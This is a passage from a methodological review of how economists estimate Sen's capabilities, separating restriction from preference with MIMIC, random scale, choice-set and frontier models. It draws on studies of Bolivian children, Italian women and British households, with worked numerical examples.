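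Krishnakumar and Ballon deliberately include a preference of this kind in their Bolivian study. They treat the mother's education as a sign of how much society values education. They describe it and the use of medical services as part of a household's "supply" of encouragement, and place both among the causes of capability. This is defensible for a child, because an eight-year-old cannot choose her parents' attitudes, and indifference at home may restrict her just as a missing school would. But if the question is what the family as a whole could do, the same indifference is a preference. The researcher has to decide whose capability the model represents, because the correlations are the same in both cases.

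### Causes of capability or conversion factors

Researchers must also decide which equation each variable belongs in. In Sen's account, conversion factors help determine the capability set, but the Bolivian model places conversion later, between capability and achievement. The model can therefore give a high capability score to a child whose circumstances stop her from learning.

The difference can reverse a comparison between two children. Suppose a Spanish speaker and a Quechua speaker attend the same school, where all lessons are in Spanish, and both score 10 on a reading test. Spanish speakers average 10 on this test and Quechua speakers average 8. Suppose also that half of the remaining variation is noise, so the best estimate of a child's capability is halfway between the level predicted from her background and the level indicated by her test result.

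If language is treated as a cause of capability, the Quechua speaker's predicted capability is 8 and her test indicates 10, so the estimate is 9. If language is treated as a conversion factor, her predicted capability is 10, the same as everyone else's, and her test, corrected by two points for the handicap, indicates 12, so the estimate is 11. The Spanish speaker's estimate is 10 in both cases. The Quechua speaker's estimated capability is therefore lower than her classmate's when the researcher models language as a cause, and higher when the researcher models it as a conversion factor.

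Krishnakumar and Ballon classify children as indigenous if they speak an indigenous language and treat this as a conversion factor. Indigenous children did slightly worse on all three education indicators. If this is because lessons are in Spanish, these children face a restriction, and the model corrects their capability scores in the wrong direction.

A little algebra shows why the data cannot settle the matter. Let w be the variable in dispute, and let it affect both capability and the indicators:

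capability = b × w + e

indicator = λ × capability + δ × w + noise.

For any number k, subtracting k × w from everyone's capability and adding λ × k to each indicator's δ changes the capability scores but leaves every predicted outcome the same. To rule this out, the researcher has to make an assumption in advance, such as that w has no direct effect on one of the indicators. If w is language, for example, it might directly affect reading but not arithmetic. The data can then help estimate the rest, but the result depends on that assumption.

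Studies differ in which variables they treat as causes of capability and which as conversion variables. A study of Bolivia treats household spending as a cause of capability and being poor as a conversion variable, although the two are nearly the same thing. It includes living in a town and living in a main city in both groups. It treats age and sex as conversion variables, whereas Coste enters them as possible causes of capability in Senegal and keeps only the effects significant at the 10 per cent level. A significance test can show that age is related to the outcomes, but not which role it plays. Andreassen and Di Tommaso acknowledge a similar choice in their study of Italian women, where employment could reflect either freedom or preference.

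The number of siblings in school, another awkward case, is strongly associated with literacy in Bolivia (0.45). Krishnakumar and Ballon take this to mean that children in school help one another, but a family with several children in school may also live near a good school or have parents who care about education. Because the variable is in the measurement equation, the model removes all of these influences from the capability score, even though living near a good school is clearly an opportunity.

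These choices affect the study's most practical result, a ranking of Bolivia's nine departments. Potosí ranks ninth in educational achievement but fifth in knowledge capability. Krishnakumar and Ballon suggest that such a gap might mean that people are not making full use of their opportunities. Some of the gap comes from the way the ranking counts ties. Potosí shares fifth place with two other departments, so it could equally be seventh. Beni ranks eighth in achievement and sixth in capability, but it shares sixth place with one other department and both are last, so its apparent gap comes from the tie counting. The rest of Potosí's gap depends on how the model weights the indicators and which variables it treats as conversion factors. If many children in Potosí work or speak Quechua, the model will assign them opportunities that they may not have.

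Averaging the scores is also a problem, because Krishnakumar and Ballon describe them as "purely ordinal", meaning that only their order is meaningful. Suppose one department has two children with scores of 0.1 and 0.7, and another has two with 0.3 and 0.4. The first department has the higher average, 0.40 against 0.35. Taking the square root of every score keeps all four children in the same order, but gives the second department the higher average, 0.59 against 0.58. Ranking departments by their averages therefore requires a stronger assumption about the scale than Krishnakumar and Ballon make.

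The comparison between the two capabilities has the same weakness. Krishnakumar and Ballon conclude from the average scores, 0.40 for knowledge and 0.15 for living conditions, that the children are better off in knowledge. But each scale runs from the lowest score in the sample to the highest, so a few exceptionally well-housed children would be enough to stretch the living conditions scale and lower the average for everyone else.

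### Tests on simulated societies

Survey data cannot show whether these scores are accurate, because nobody knows the respondents' true capabilities. Krishnakumar and Chávez-Juárez (2016), in *Estimating Capabilities with Structural Equation Models*, therefore used an agent-based model, a program in which simulated individuals with different characteristics, behaviour and capability sets make their own decisions. They applied a MIMIC model to the simulated data and compared its estimates with the true capabilities.

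They kept the simulation program separate from the statistical model because generating data from the MIMIC equations would have made the model's assumptions true by construction, and the test far too easy. In their simulated society, the estimates tracked the true capabilities.

They also compared two ways of calculating a person's score. Standard factor scores use the whole model, including the person's achievements. The linear predictor uses only the structural part, β × cause, so it doesn't use the person's achievements once the model has been estimated. The linear predictor gave better results.

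Ignoring information about a person can improve an estimate, probably because achievements reflect preferences as well as capability. Suppose that a share q of the variation in the latent variable comes from preferences and the rest from capability, and that the two are unrelated. Even with no noise in the indicators, the correlation between the latent variable and true capability is √(1 − q). It falls from 1 when q is zero to 0.87 when q is a quarter, 0.71 at a half and 0.50 at three quarters.

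If the causes affect capability but not preferences, the linear predictor leaves preferences out. Its correlation with true capability is √(R²/(1 − q)), where R² is the share of the latent variable's variation that the causes explain. This correlation is higher than the latent variable's when q is greater than 1 − √R².

Under this rule, the Bolivian figures imply that the linear predictor would be the better guide to living conditions if preferences made up more than about a third of the variation. For knowledge, the threshold is about three quarters. Below that level, the linear predictor discards too much, because it gives the same score to all children in the same recorded circumstances and so ignores 93.5 per cent of the variation. To choose the right score, a researcher would need to know how much preferences matter, which is close to what the researcher was using the model to find out.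 If the causes also affect preferences, as a mother's education may, the linear predictor is biased too.

Chávez-Juárez and Krishnakumar (2020), in *CapMod*, developed the idea into a tool for other researchers. They calibrated a simulated society to the Mexican economy, and it reproduces many known facts about that economy. The simulation records both the functionings and the capabilities of its inhabitants and produces data similar to a household survey. They ran it 25 times with different random starting points and published the data, so anyone can test a new method on them.

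Running the program 25 times shows whether a method did well by luck, but all 25 runs describe the same kind of society. The paper warns that simple averages of functionings could work well in its simulation, where functionings and capabilities are closely related, but fail in a society where people cannot reach their capabilities. The warning also applies to more sophisticated methods that rely on functionings. The simulation also leaves out the influence of neighbours, which may be an important source of restrictions in reality.

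The programmer of a simulated society decides how much people's tastes vary and whether one taste affects several achievements. A method's success in the simulation is therefore reassuring only to the extent that real people's tastes resemble the simulated ones in these ways. The most informative test would be to gradually increase the influence of tastes that affect several achievements and see at what point each method fails. CapMod's adjustable parameters and public source code make such experiments possible.

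### Bayesian estimates

Later work has mostly kept the idea of a latent capability but changed how it is estimated. Bayesian methods start with a probability distribution over the possible values and use the data to update it. This gives a range of probable values for each person, so a researcher can report, say, a 70 per cent chance that a woman's capability is below average. Unlike a single score, this shows how uncertain the estimate is, but it covers only the uncertainty included in the model. In the town where only tastes differ, a Bayesian model with enough indicators would still give a probability near 100 per cent that the families with livestock lacked the capability for good housing.

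Henderson and Follett (2020), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating human capabilities*, combined Bayesian inference with stochastic frontier analysis, which economists developed to estimate the most a firm could produce from its inputs and how far it falls short. Frontier analysis suits the capability approach in one respect, because it distinguishes what is attainable from what happened.

Henderson and Follett later used estimated capabilities to decide who should receive social assistance, in *Targeting social safety net programs on human capabilities*. They used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and does not assume linear relationships. They tested it on simulated data and on data from a field experiment in Indonesia, and compared it with a full means test, a proxy means test (which estimates a household's resources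 from things that are easier to check, such as its assets) and selection by the community. Their method picked out a "fundamentally different and arguably more disadvantaged" group of people, so the choice of measure matters a great deal to who gets help. It is harder to establish that this group is more disadvantaged, because that depends partly on whether one accepts the capability estimates.

Beadle, Kansiime and Jantsch (2026), in *Operationalizing Sen's capability approach using Bayesian item response theory*, made a more fundamental change by replacing the indicators with survey questions about the opportunities people think they have. The surveys covered four countries in Southeast Europe. Item response theory, which researchers also use to score exams, estimates how strongly each question is related to the latent variable and how much of it a person needs before she is likely to give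 a higher answer. Kosovo had the highest overall capability but did comparatively badly on the environment, while Moldova had low overall capability but did well on the social dimension.

Beadle and colleagues checked the model by simulating answers from it and comparing them with the real answers, which again tests only how well the model fits the data.

Even so, the new questions deal with shared preferences more directly than any improvement in estimation could. A family that could afford a better house but prefers livestock can now report that it has the option. But people's outlook may then bias the estimates in place of their preferences. An optimist may rate all her opportunities highly, and someone who has adapted to having few may not notice what is missing. Either attitude would affect every answer, so it would appear in the model's estimates as capability.

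## Choice models that separate restriction from preference

A latent-variable model may give the same score to a woman who likes staying at home and a woman whose husband keeps her there. John Dagsvik, an economist at Statistics Norway, proposed separate equations for preferences and restrictions. In his random scale model, each person chooses the option she likes best from her capability set, and the researcher sees her choice but not the set. The researcher estimates how likely people are to have an option, and how likely they are to choose it when they have it.

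### Two kinds of probability

The choice probabilities follow from the assumptions behind the log-sum value of a set. With v again standing for an option's typical value to a person, the probability that she chooses option j from capability set C is

P(j from C) = exp(v of j) / (sum of exp(v) over all options in C).

In practice v depends on characteristics that the researcher believes affect preferences, such as age.

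The formula implies that the odds between two options are the same in every set that contains both. Suppose a woman with complete freedom would have a 20 per cent chance of choosing a low level of activity, 30 per cent a middle level and 50 per cent a high level. If the high level is unavailable to her, the other two keep their odds of two to three, so her chances become 40 and 60 per cent. Dagsvik describes this property as a kind of rationality that holds on average. The property lets a researcher predict what people would choose from a set they do not have.

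The restriction probability r(C) is the chance that a person's capability set is C. It depends on characteristics that the researcher believes affect restrictions, such as where the person lives. Researchers usually give it the same mathematical form as the choice probabilities, but only for convenience, since no theory of how husbands, employers or bus companies behave implies that form.

The probability of observing a person with option j combines the two:

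Q(j) = sum over all sets C of P(j from C) × r(C).

This formula goes back to a 1977 paper by the econometrician Charles Manski. Suppose that 10 per cent of women like the one above can choose only the low level, 20 per cent can choose the low or middle level, and 70 per cent can choose any level. The share at the low level is then 10 + (20 × 0.4) + (70 × 0.2) = 32 per cent. For every 100 women, a survey would record only that 32 are at the low level, although 10 of them had no alternative, 8 turned down the middle level and 14 turned down both higher levels.

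### Italian women's freedom of movement

In *Estimating capabilities with random scale models*, Andreassen and Di Tommaso applied the method to a telephone survey on violence against women that Italy's statistical institute carried out in 2006. They kept 17,350 women aged 26 to 65 who had a partner, because they wanted to study restrictions that partners impose.

The survey asked about eight activities: meeting friends, going to the cinema or theatre, sport, clubs and politics, other outings, evenings out, shopping, and driving. These can be combined in 256 ways, too many to model separately, so Andreassen and Di Tommaso counted how many activities each woman took part in. They grouped the counts into three levels, which define their three nested capability sets.

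| Activity level | Number of activities | Share of women | Sets a woman at this level could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 2 | 26.2% | Low only; low and middle; all three levels |
| Middle | 3 | 19.7% | Low and middle; all three levels |
| High | 4 to 8 | 54.1% | All three levels |

Every woman at the high level therefore counts as unrestricted, so at most 45.9 per cent of the sample can be restricted, whatever the model estimates. This ceiling depends on where the high level begins. An earlier version of the study, *Measuring capabilities with random scale models* (Andreassen, Dagsvik and Di Tommaso, 2013), notes that only 36.0 per cent of women would count as unrestricted by definition if the high level began at five activities.

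The threshold of four activities is generous. A woman who drives, shops, meets friends and goes out in the evening has full freedom of movement on this definition, even if her husband forbids her to play sport or join a club. The survey also did not record whether women did these things alone or with their husbands, as Andreassen and colleagues point out, so a woman who is allowed out only when accompanied could count as free.

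In Andreassen and Di Tommaso's preferred version of the model, preferences depend on a woman's age and education. Restrictions depend on her health, whether she works, the region she lives in, her partner's education, how much older he is, and whether he has been physically, sexually or psychologically violent to her.

They estimate that 24.9 per cent of the women are restricted. About half of these, 12.7 per cent of the sample, can choose only the low level, and the other 12.2 per cent can choose the low or middle level. If nobody were restricted, the share of the sample at the high level would rise by 16.6 percentage points, from 54.1 to 70.7 per cent. About a third of the restricted women would still be below the high level.

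The risk of restriction is 53.7 per cent for a southern woman in poor health who has no job and whose partner is psychologically violent, poorly educated and seven and a half years older than she is. The lowest risk, 6.6 per cent, is for a healthy, employed northern woman whose better-educated, slightly younger partner has been physically or sexually violent to her.

The last detail follows from the data, in which physical and sexual violence is slightly more common among active women. Andreassen and Di Tommaso suggest that some men may become violent when their partners go out more, not that violence makes women freer. Violence would then be partly a result of freedom, although the model includes it as a cause. Removing the two violence variables reduces the number of restricted women by only 0.9 per cent.

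Education is a more serious problem. A university degree raises the probability of a high activity level by 29 percentage points, and because education is one of the model's preference variables, this whole effect is counted as a difference in what women want. But the survey has no data on income, and Andreassen and Di Tommaso acknowledge that education may partly stand in for it. If women with little schooling stay in because they cannot afford the cinema, the model counts this as a preference and underestimates how many women are restricted.

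The assumption of constant odds also affects the prediction. The model predicts that 2,336 women would leave the low level if nobody were restricted. About a fifth of them, 462 women, could already have done three activities and chose to do fewer. They are predicted to move because, under constant odds, the same proportion of women from each lower level would switch to a newly available high level. But a woman who turned down three activities is unlikely to want four. Dagsvik's more general models, which allow for similar options, would let neighbouring levels be closer substitutes.

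### One observed share, two explanations

A case with only two levels, active and inactive, shows what the estimates depend on. Andreassen and colleagues use it in their appendix. A woman is active only if she wants to be and is free to be, so

share active = share who want to be × share who are free to be.

Suppose that 40 per cent of women in a town are active.

| | Want to be active | Free to be active | Observed active | Active without restrictions | Gain |
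|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction is the main cause | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% | 40 points |
| Preference is the main cause | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 10 points |

Both explanations fit the observed 40 per cent exactly, but removing restrictions would raise that figure four times as much under one as under the other. The gain could be as low as 0 points, if everyone is free and only 40 per cent are interested, or as high as 60, if everyone is interested and only 40 per cent are free. A larger survey would not narrow this range.

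The multiplication also assumes that women who are free to go out want to do so as often as similar women who are not free. This assumption fails if women who cannot go out have stopped wanting to (an adaptive preference).

The same product appears in the three-level Italian model, because a woman reaches the high level only if she has the full set and chooses that level from it. The estimates imply that 75.1 per cent of women are free to reach the high level and 70.7 per cent would choose it if they could. If 90 per cent were free and 60 per cent would choose it, the observed share would be similar, at 54 per cent, but removing restrictions would raise it by only 6 points.

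### What exclusion assumptions can settle

To separate the two shares, a researcher needs exclusion assumptions, which are assumptions that a variable affects restrictions but not preferences, or the reverse. Economists use the same kind of assumption to separate supply from demand. For example, a frost reduces the supply of oranges without changing how much people like them, so economists can learn something about demand from the sales and prices that follow.

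Suppose the town has a bus service in some districts and not in others, and the shares of active women are as follows.

| | Bus | No bus |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 80% | 40% |
| Over 45 | 40% | 20% |

If the bus affects only whether women are free to go out, and age affects only whether they want to, then the bus doubles the share who are free, and the younger women are twice as likely to want to go out. Without these assumptions, every woman in the table might be free to go out, and those who like going out might have moved to districts with buses.

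The exclusion assumptions still do not determine the overall level of freedom. Perhaps all women with a bus and half of those without one are free to go out, while 80 per cent of younger women and 40 per cent of older women want to. Or perhaps 80 per cent of women with a bus and 40 per cent of those without one are free to go out, while all younger women and half of older women want to. Both versions give the same four figures. But removing every restriction would raise the share of younger women without a bus who go out by 40 percentage points in the first version and 60 in the second.

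A table with one yes-or-no variable on each side does not identify the model. Any three of the figures determine the fourth (80 × 20 = 40 × 40), so there are only three equations for four unknown parameters. Andreassen and Di Tommaso discuss a table of this kind in an appendix. They count four equations and suggest that the model may therefore be identified, although they warn that counting cannot prove it.

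One way to fix the level is to know that some group is completely free. If every woman with a bus can go out, then 80 per cent of younger women must want to. Andreassen and Di Tommaso designated no such group except the women already at the high level, who do not help because they are selected by their behaviour. Their estimate of how many women have the full set therefore depends on the exact shape of the probability curves.

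The shape can be surprisingly informative. Suppose that 40 per cent of women are active at age 30, 33.3 per cent at 40 and 25 per cent at 50. Suppose also that one of the two shares is the same at every age, and that the odds of the other fall by a constant factor each decade, as they would in the model. Only one pair of shares fits: one constant at 50 per cent, and the other falling from 80 to 66.7 to 50 per cent. (Its odds are 4, then 2, then 1.)

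But the curve cannot show which share of women is free to be active and which share wants to be. If age affects only preferences, half the women are free to be active and 80 per cent of 30-year-olds want to be, so removing restrictions would raise activity at that age by 40 percentage points. If age affects only restrictions, half the women want to be active and 80 per cent of 30-year-olds are free to be, so removing restrictions would raise it by 10 points. These are the same two explanations as for the town's 40 per cent, and choosing between them depends entirely on the exclusion assumption about age.

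The shape of the curve is also an assumption. If the constant share is 80 per cent, the other share must fall from 50 to 41.7 to 31.3 per cent, so its odds drop by 29 per cent in one decade and 36 per cent in the next. The model rules this out because it requires the odds to fall at a steady rate, but nobody has a good reason to think that preferences or restrictions change so regularly with age.

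Dagsvik describes a related problem in choices between regions. Each region contains many jobs and homes that the researcher cannot see, and people's choices depend on the number of these options multiplied by how attractive each one is. A region with 200 jobs will draw as many people as one with 100 jobs that are twice as attractive. He suggests using surveys in which people choose among hypothetical options, since everyone then faces the same known set. In the town, if 80 per cent of women said they would go out when free to do so, one could divide the 40 per cent who do go out by 80 per cent and conclude that half are free. This is a sensible use of outside information, although Dagsvik notes that people may find it hard to judge options they have never experienced.

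### Moving health and work from restrictions to preferences

Andreassen and Di Tommaso recognized that others might classify their variables differently. Poor health can stop a woman from going out, but it can also make her want to stay in. A job can bring money and contacts, or leave her too tired for other activities. They therefore re-estimated the model with health and work as influences on preferences.

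| | Health and work affect restrictions | Health and work affect preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Can only choose the low level | 12.7% | 3.8% |
| Can choose the low or middle level | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| All restricted women | 24.9% | 23.4% |
| Additional women at the high level if nobody were restricted | 16.6% | 15.4% |

They describe the results as fairly robust, and the last two rows support this, but the split between the two restricted groups is not robust. The number of women who can only choose the low level is 2,201 if health and work affect restrictions, but 662 if they affect preferences. All of these women are necessarily among the 4,548 at the low level, so the share of the least active women who had no alternative is 48 per cent under the first assumption and 15 per cent under the second. A government that wanted to help the most confined women would need to know which figure is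 right.

The preferred version fits the data somewhat better with the same number of parameters. When Andreassen and Di Tommaso put health into both parts of the model, its effect on preferences was not significant at the 5 per cent level. These results are some evidence for treating health as a restriction, but they depend on the assumed curves and on which part of the model contains each of the other variables. Andreassen and Di Tommaso do not rely on this evidence. They write that the choice must rest on "information or assumptions outside the data", and that treating health and work as restrictions seems more intuitive to them.

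The agreement between the two totals is also less reassuring than it looks, because both versions keep the most influential variables. Both treat a partner's low education only as a source of restriction. It has the largest effect of any yes-or-no restriction variable, reducing the probability of having the full set by 10 percentage points in one version and 6 in the other. But couples often share tastes, and a woman who prefers quiet evenings at home may have chosen a man who does too. If so, the model counts part of her preference as a restriction. Using education in place of income causes an error in the opposite direction, but the two errors may not cancel out.

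The confidence intervals cover only sampling error, on the assumption that every variable is in the right place. For the highest-risk group, the estimate is 53.7 per cent, with an interval from 49.9 to 57.5 per cent. Moving health and work lowers the estimate to 48.1 per cent, below that interval.

### Unobserved choice sets in the rest of economics

Economists who study shopping, schools and hospitals face the same problem, because a customer may never have heard of a brand and a hospital may have no free beds. According to *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019), the most common response is to assume that everyone can choose every option, or some known selection of them. Researchers who assume this mistake every restriction for a preference. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a survey of the field, calls learning about preferences without this assumption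 "a formidable task". In the worst case, people's choices depend entirely on which options they had and reveal nothing about their preferences.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, proved that any model in which people choose from limited sets can be matched by one in which everyone has every option, if the sets do not change with prices or incomes. For each person, they rescale the values of the options she has to lie between 0 and 1, then add the options she lacks, with values between −2 and −1. She never picks an added option, so her choices stay the same at every price and income. Without further assumptions, the model with no restrictions will always fit the data as well as the one with them.

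Economists do not always need to separate restriction from preference. Bhattacharya and Martin show that an economist who knows how demand varies with prices and income can work out how much money would compensate people for a price change, as long as their choice sets stay the same. A higher price for a car does not harm someone who cannot buy it or someone who would never want it, so the economist does not need to tell them apart.

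The distinction between restriction and preference matters for capability because the question is what people would gain from options they lack. Someone who wants a car but cannot get one would gain a great deal, while someone who dislikes cars would gain nothing. Bhattacharya and Martin give an example of the reverse case, in which consumers lose an option. Some of them stop noticing a product as soon as its price rises above zero, and their loss could be any size without changing the demand an economist observes at any price in the example.

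They also identify a condition under which restrictions become visible. If everyone who has an option would choose it for a large enough payment, then as the payment rises, the share who choose it will approach the share who have it. If cinema attendance stopped rising at 80 per cent however large the payment, the remaining 20 per cent must be unable to go. This would not work for a person keeping a religious fast, who may refuse food for any sum. The payments must also leave people's capability sets unchanged, which is unlikely when the restriction is poverty, since the money would pay for the bus fare to the cinema.

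Another method uses asymmetries in how people respond to prices. In standard models where everyone sees every product, the price of A affects demand for B as much as the price of B affects demand for A. In 2021, Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl used departures from this symmetry to detect products that consumers had overlooked. But the symmetry holds only if income does not affect which product people choose. Bhattacharya and Martin construct a market where everyone considers every product, yet one response is still larger because spare money is worth more to people who buy A. The method is also hard to apply to capabilities, since activities such as meeting friends have no posted price.

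The most promising approach for capability research uses exclusion assumptions, but with better variables than the Italian survey offered. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, show that a researcher can recover both preferences and choice sets with one variable that affects only preferences and another that affects only the sets. They also prove that the model is not identified if either variable is missing. With both variables, the model requires few assumptions about the shape of the curves and allows people with different preferences to have systematically different sets.

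Agarwal and Somaini applied the method to kidney dialysis in California, where patients usually need treatment three times a week and clinics can turn them away. To shift the choice sets, they used how busy a clinic was, compared with its normal level, when the patient started dialysis, and to shift preferences, they used the clinic's distance from the patient's home. Busy clinics admitted fewer new patients, and patients travelled further when the clinics near them were unusually busy. The estimated probability that a patient's first-choice clinic would accept them was 59.1 per cent. Ignoring these refusals would make the largest clinics wrongly appear to be the most popular.

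These exclusion assumptions could also fail. Patients may avoid a crowded clinic because they expect worse care, and a clinic may prefer patients who live nearby. But a temporary rise in caseload is much less likely to be related to a patient's tastes than a husband's schooling is to his wife's tastes. For freedom of movement, a comparable approach might use the unexpected closure of a bus route and a second variable that changes how much women want to go out but not whether they can.

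Following the same people over time can replace some of these assumptions. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, use at least three choices by each person. Someone who buys cereals 1, 2 and 1 probably chooses from a smaller set than someone who buys 1, 2 and 3. The method requires each person's set to stay the same. It also requires the number of different sets to be small, which is true if the sets are nested, as in the Italian study. This second requirement is unnecessary with longer records. Aguiar and Kashaev found that ignoring differences in choice sets in American household purchase data biased estimates of how consumers respond to prices.

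For capability, the difficulty is another of their assumptions, that people sometimes choose each of the options they have. This is reasonable for buying cereal, but a woman who has always been free to join a political party and has never wanted to will appear not to have the option. The main version of the method also assumes that a person's tastes vary independently from one occasion to the next, given her option set and recorded characteristics, so it cannot distinguish a lasting dislike from a lasting restriction.

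Even a researcher who could see everyone's options would have to ask how people came to have them. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery app in a city where half the users prefer sushi and half prefer pizza. The app usually shows an expensive new sushi restaurant to the sushi lovers but not to the pizza lovers. Nobody orders from the new restaurant. The old sushi restaurant gets 90 per cent of the orders placed by users who see the new one and 10 per cent of those placed by users who do not. This difference arises because the app has sorted users by taste, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the new restaurant makes the old one more attractive.

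Wang proves that if options can depend on preferences in this way, any pattern of choices is compatible with perfectly consistent choosers. The data can still narrow down what people would choose if everyone saw the same options. In the example, if all users saw only the old sushi restaurant and the pizzeria, exactly 50 per cent would choose the sushi restaurant. If everyone also saw the new restaurant, between 45 and 50 per cent would choose the old sushi restaurant, because the few sushi customers who have not seen the new restaurant might prefer it.

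Exact answers require data from several markets where tastes differ but the same rule decides which options each person sees. The rule can depend on a person's preferences only through what she would choose from the options shown to her. A delivery company might well use one such rule in every city. Assuming a common rule is a much stronger assumption for freedom of movement, where thousands of separate families, employers and councils impose restrictions for their own reasons.

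## Estimates from comparable people, resources and repeated observation

Few surveys contain a variable that clearly affects only restrictions or only preferences. Without one, a researcher can look for other evidence that a person could have chosen something she did not. A similar person may have chosen it, her wage may show that she could have afforded it, or she may have chosen it herself on another day. All such evidence depends on assuming that options are the same in different cases, such as for two people with equal incomes or for one person on different days.

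### Distance from the best performers

Frontier analysis, which economists developed for firms, can also measure how well people use their incomes. Binder and Broekel (2009), in *Applying a Nonparametric Efficiency Analysis to Measure Conversion Efficiency in Great Britain*, treated income as the input and functionings as the outputs. A person's conversion efficiency is how close she comes to the best achievements of people with no more income than she has.

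Suppose a survey scores health from 1 to 5 and satisfaction with housing from 1 to 7, and a researcher wants to know how efficient Dora is.

| Person | Income | Health | Housing | Health ÷ Dora's | Housing ÷ Dora's | Smaller ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | £12,000 | 3 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Eve | £12,000 | 4 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Frank | £10,000 | 5 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
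| Grace | £11,000 | 3 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Hugh | £20,000 | 5 | 7 | – | – | – |

The researcher leaves out Hugh, because he has more money than Dora, and divides everyone else's score on each functioning by hers. If both of Dora's scores were multiplied by the smaller of a person's two ratios, she would match that person on at least one functioning and overtake them on neither. Dora's overall score is the largest figure in the last column, 1.25, because Eve does at least 25 per cent better on both functionings with the same income. Dora therefore achieves 80 per cent of the benchmark (1/1.25).

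Binder and Broekel compare people only with real individuals. Some other frontier methods also allow comparisons with mixtures of individuals, such as the average of Frank and Grace. Dora's estimated capability set might then include a combination of functionings that nobody has achieved.

One exceptional person, or one mistake in the data, could set the benchmark for thousands of others. To prevent this, Binder and Broekel draw a fixed number of people at random from those with no more income than the person being assessed, score that person against them, and average the scores from 200 draws. If each draw for Dora picked two people from the first four rows, with repeats allowed, Eve would appear in 44 per cent of draws and Dora's average score would be about 1.11. People who usually do better than those drawn score below 1, and anyone scoring 1 or less counts as efficient.

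Binder and Broekel used data on 13,480 people from the British Household Panel Survey of 2006. The data covered household income per head and six functionings: mental well-being, self-rated health, highest qualification, satisfaction with housing, satisfaction with social life, and being nourished, measured by the household's weekly spending on food. They found that 49.88 per cent of people were efficient. The others had an average score of 1.20, which the paper describes as achieving about 20 per cent less than an efficient person. But a score of 1.20 means that the benchmark was 20 per cent higher than what they achieved, so they achieved about 17 per cent less.

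Older, married and self-employed people converted income more efficiently, as did Londoners and people with no health problems. Unemployed, disabled, separated, divorced and widowed people converted it less efficiently. Men and women did not differ significantly. Together these characteristics explained only 8 per cent of the variation in efficiency scores.

The result for disabled people is what Sen's theory would predict, but the method can rate people as efficient when they are badly off. Because the score depends on the smallest ratio, nobody can outperform a person who has the top mark on any one functioning. A woman who is ill, depressed and lonely but "completely satisfied" with her flat therefore counts as efficient. People can qualify this way on any of the six functionings, which may account for much of the half of the sample rated efficient. The poorest person in the survey is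 also efficient, because there is nobody poorer to compare her with. Binder and Broekel recognise that their measure can hide severe poverty and recommend using it only alongside people's actual achievements.

The size of the scores depends on how the survey numbers its answers. Moving from the second to the third level of education counts as a 50 per cent improvement. If the survey had numbered the levels from 11 to 17, the same step would count as 8 per cent.

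The way the data were measured may also partly explain the result for married people. Income is per head, but food spending is for the whole household. A couple with £12,000 each will usually spend more on groceries than a single person with £12,000, and so will appear better nourished on the same income. The finding on men and women has a similar weakness, because a husband and wife are recorded as having the same income and nourishment even if he eats most of the food.

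### Why a person may seem inefficient

Dora's inefficiency could have at least three explanations. She may have arthritis, in which case no use of her income would give her Eve's health. She may be able to live as Eve does but prefer to spend her money and evenings restoring a boat. Or she may have filled in the questionnaire on a bad day. The random draws reduce the influence of errors in other people's answers, but not the influence of errors in her own.

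The first two explanations have opposite implications for her capability set. If she is restoring a boat, the set includes Eve's combination of health and housing, but if she has arthritis, she could achieve that combination only with a different body. The method gives everyone with the same income the same benchmark, whereas Sen introduced conversion factors because people with the same income have different options.

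Because a person may simply have chosen other functionings, Binder and Broekel restrict the analysis to basic functionings, which serve biological needs that everyone has and so, they argue, everyone values. This argument is persuasive for health but much less so for a university degree. Four of the six functionings are self-assessed, so a tenant who has resigned himself to a damp flat will seem to use his income well. Binder and Broekel suggest that older people are more efficient because they have learned to use their resources better, but older people may also have lower expectations or own their homes outright, an advantage not counted in their income.

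Critics might object that no inefficiency would remain if a researcher included every relevant constraint. Binder and Broekel agree, and treat the unexplained part as a first estimate of unidentified constraints. But it also includes differences in taste and measurement error, and researchers cannot separate these from the constraints using the data.

### Gaps between groups

Individual tastes matter less when a researcher compares large groups, as long as tastes do not differ systematically between the groups. The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns has argued that if women achieve less of some functioning than men, they probably also have less capability for it, unless there is reason to think their preferences differ.

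Suppose 72 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women in a country work full-time. As with the active women in the earlier example, the share who work full-time equals the share who want to work full-time multiplied by the share who are free to. If men and women are equally likely to want full-time work, women must be half as likely to be free to do it. The comparison does not show how free either group is, because that depends on how many people want full-time work. If 80 per cent of each group want it, 90 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women are free to do it. If everybody wants it, the figures are 72 and 36 per cent.

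If preferences may differ between groups, a gap in what they achieve does not show a gap in what they are free to do. For example, 90 per cent of both sexes might be free to work full time, while 80 per cent of men but only 40 per cent of women want to. The inference is therefore strongest for functionings that nearly everyone wants, such as surviving childhood. It is weaker for paid work, where people argue most about whether the gap is a matter of choice.

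Even a proven difference in preferences would not settle that argument, because a girl who grows up expecting to stay at home may come to want that. Burchardt (2005), in *Incomes, Functionings and Capabilities*, therefore distinguishes capability as opportunity, which takes people's preferences as given, from capability as autonomy, which also considers how their circumstances shaped those preferences. She studied what disabled and non-disabled 16-year-olds in Britain hoped for and what they had achieved by 26. If disabled teenagers aim lower because they expect to be turned away, a researcher who looked only at whether they fulfilled their ambitions would miss the restriction.

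Comparing groups also cannot detect a restriction that both groups face. If a town has no buses, men and women may be equally unable to leave. A gap in averages does not show which individuals are restricted, since some women in the example have every option that men have.

### Disabled and non-disabled people

Comparisons by disability have an advantage over comparisons by sex, because an impairment often seems more likely to change what people can do than what they want. Dubois and Trani (2009), in *Extending the capability paradigm to address the complexity of disability*, describe a 2005 national survey of randomly sampled households in Afghanistan. The survey allowed researchers to use the situation of non-disabled people to estimate how disabled people would live without their disabilities.

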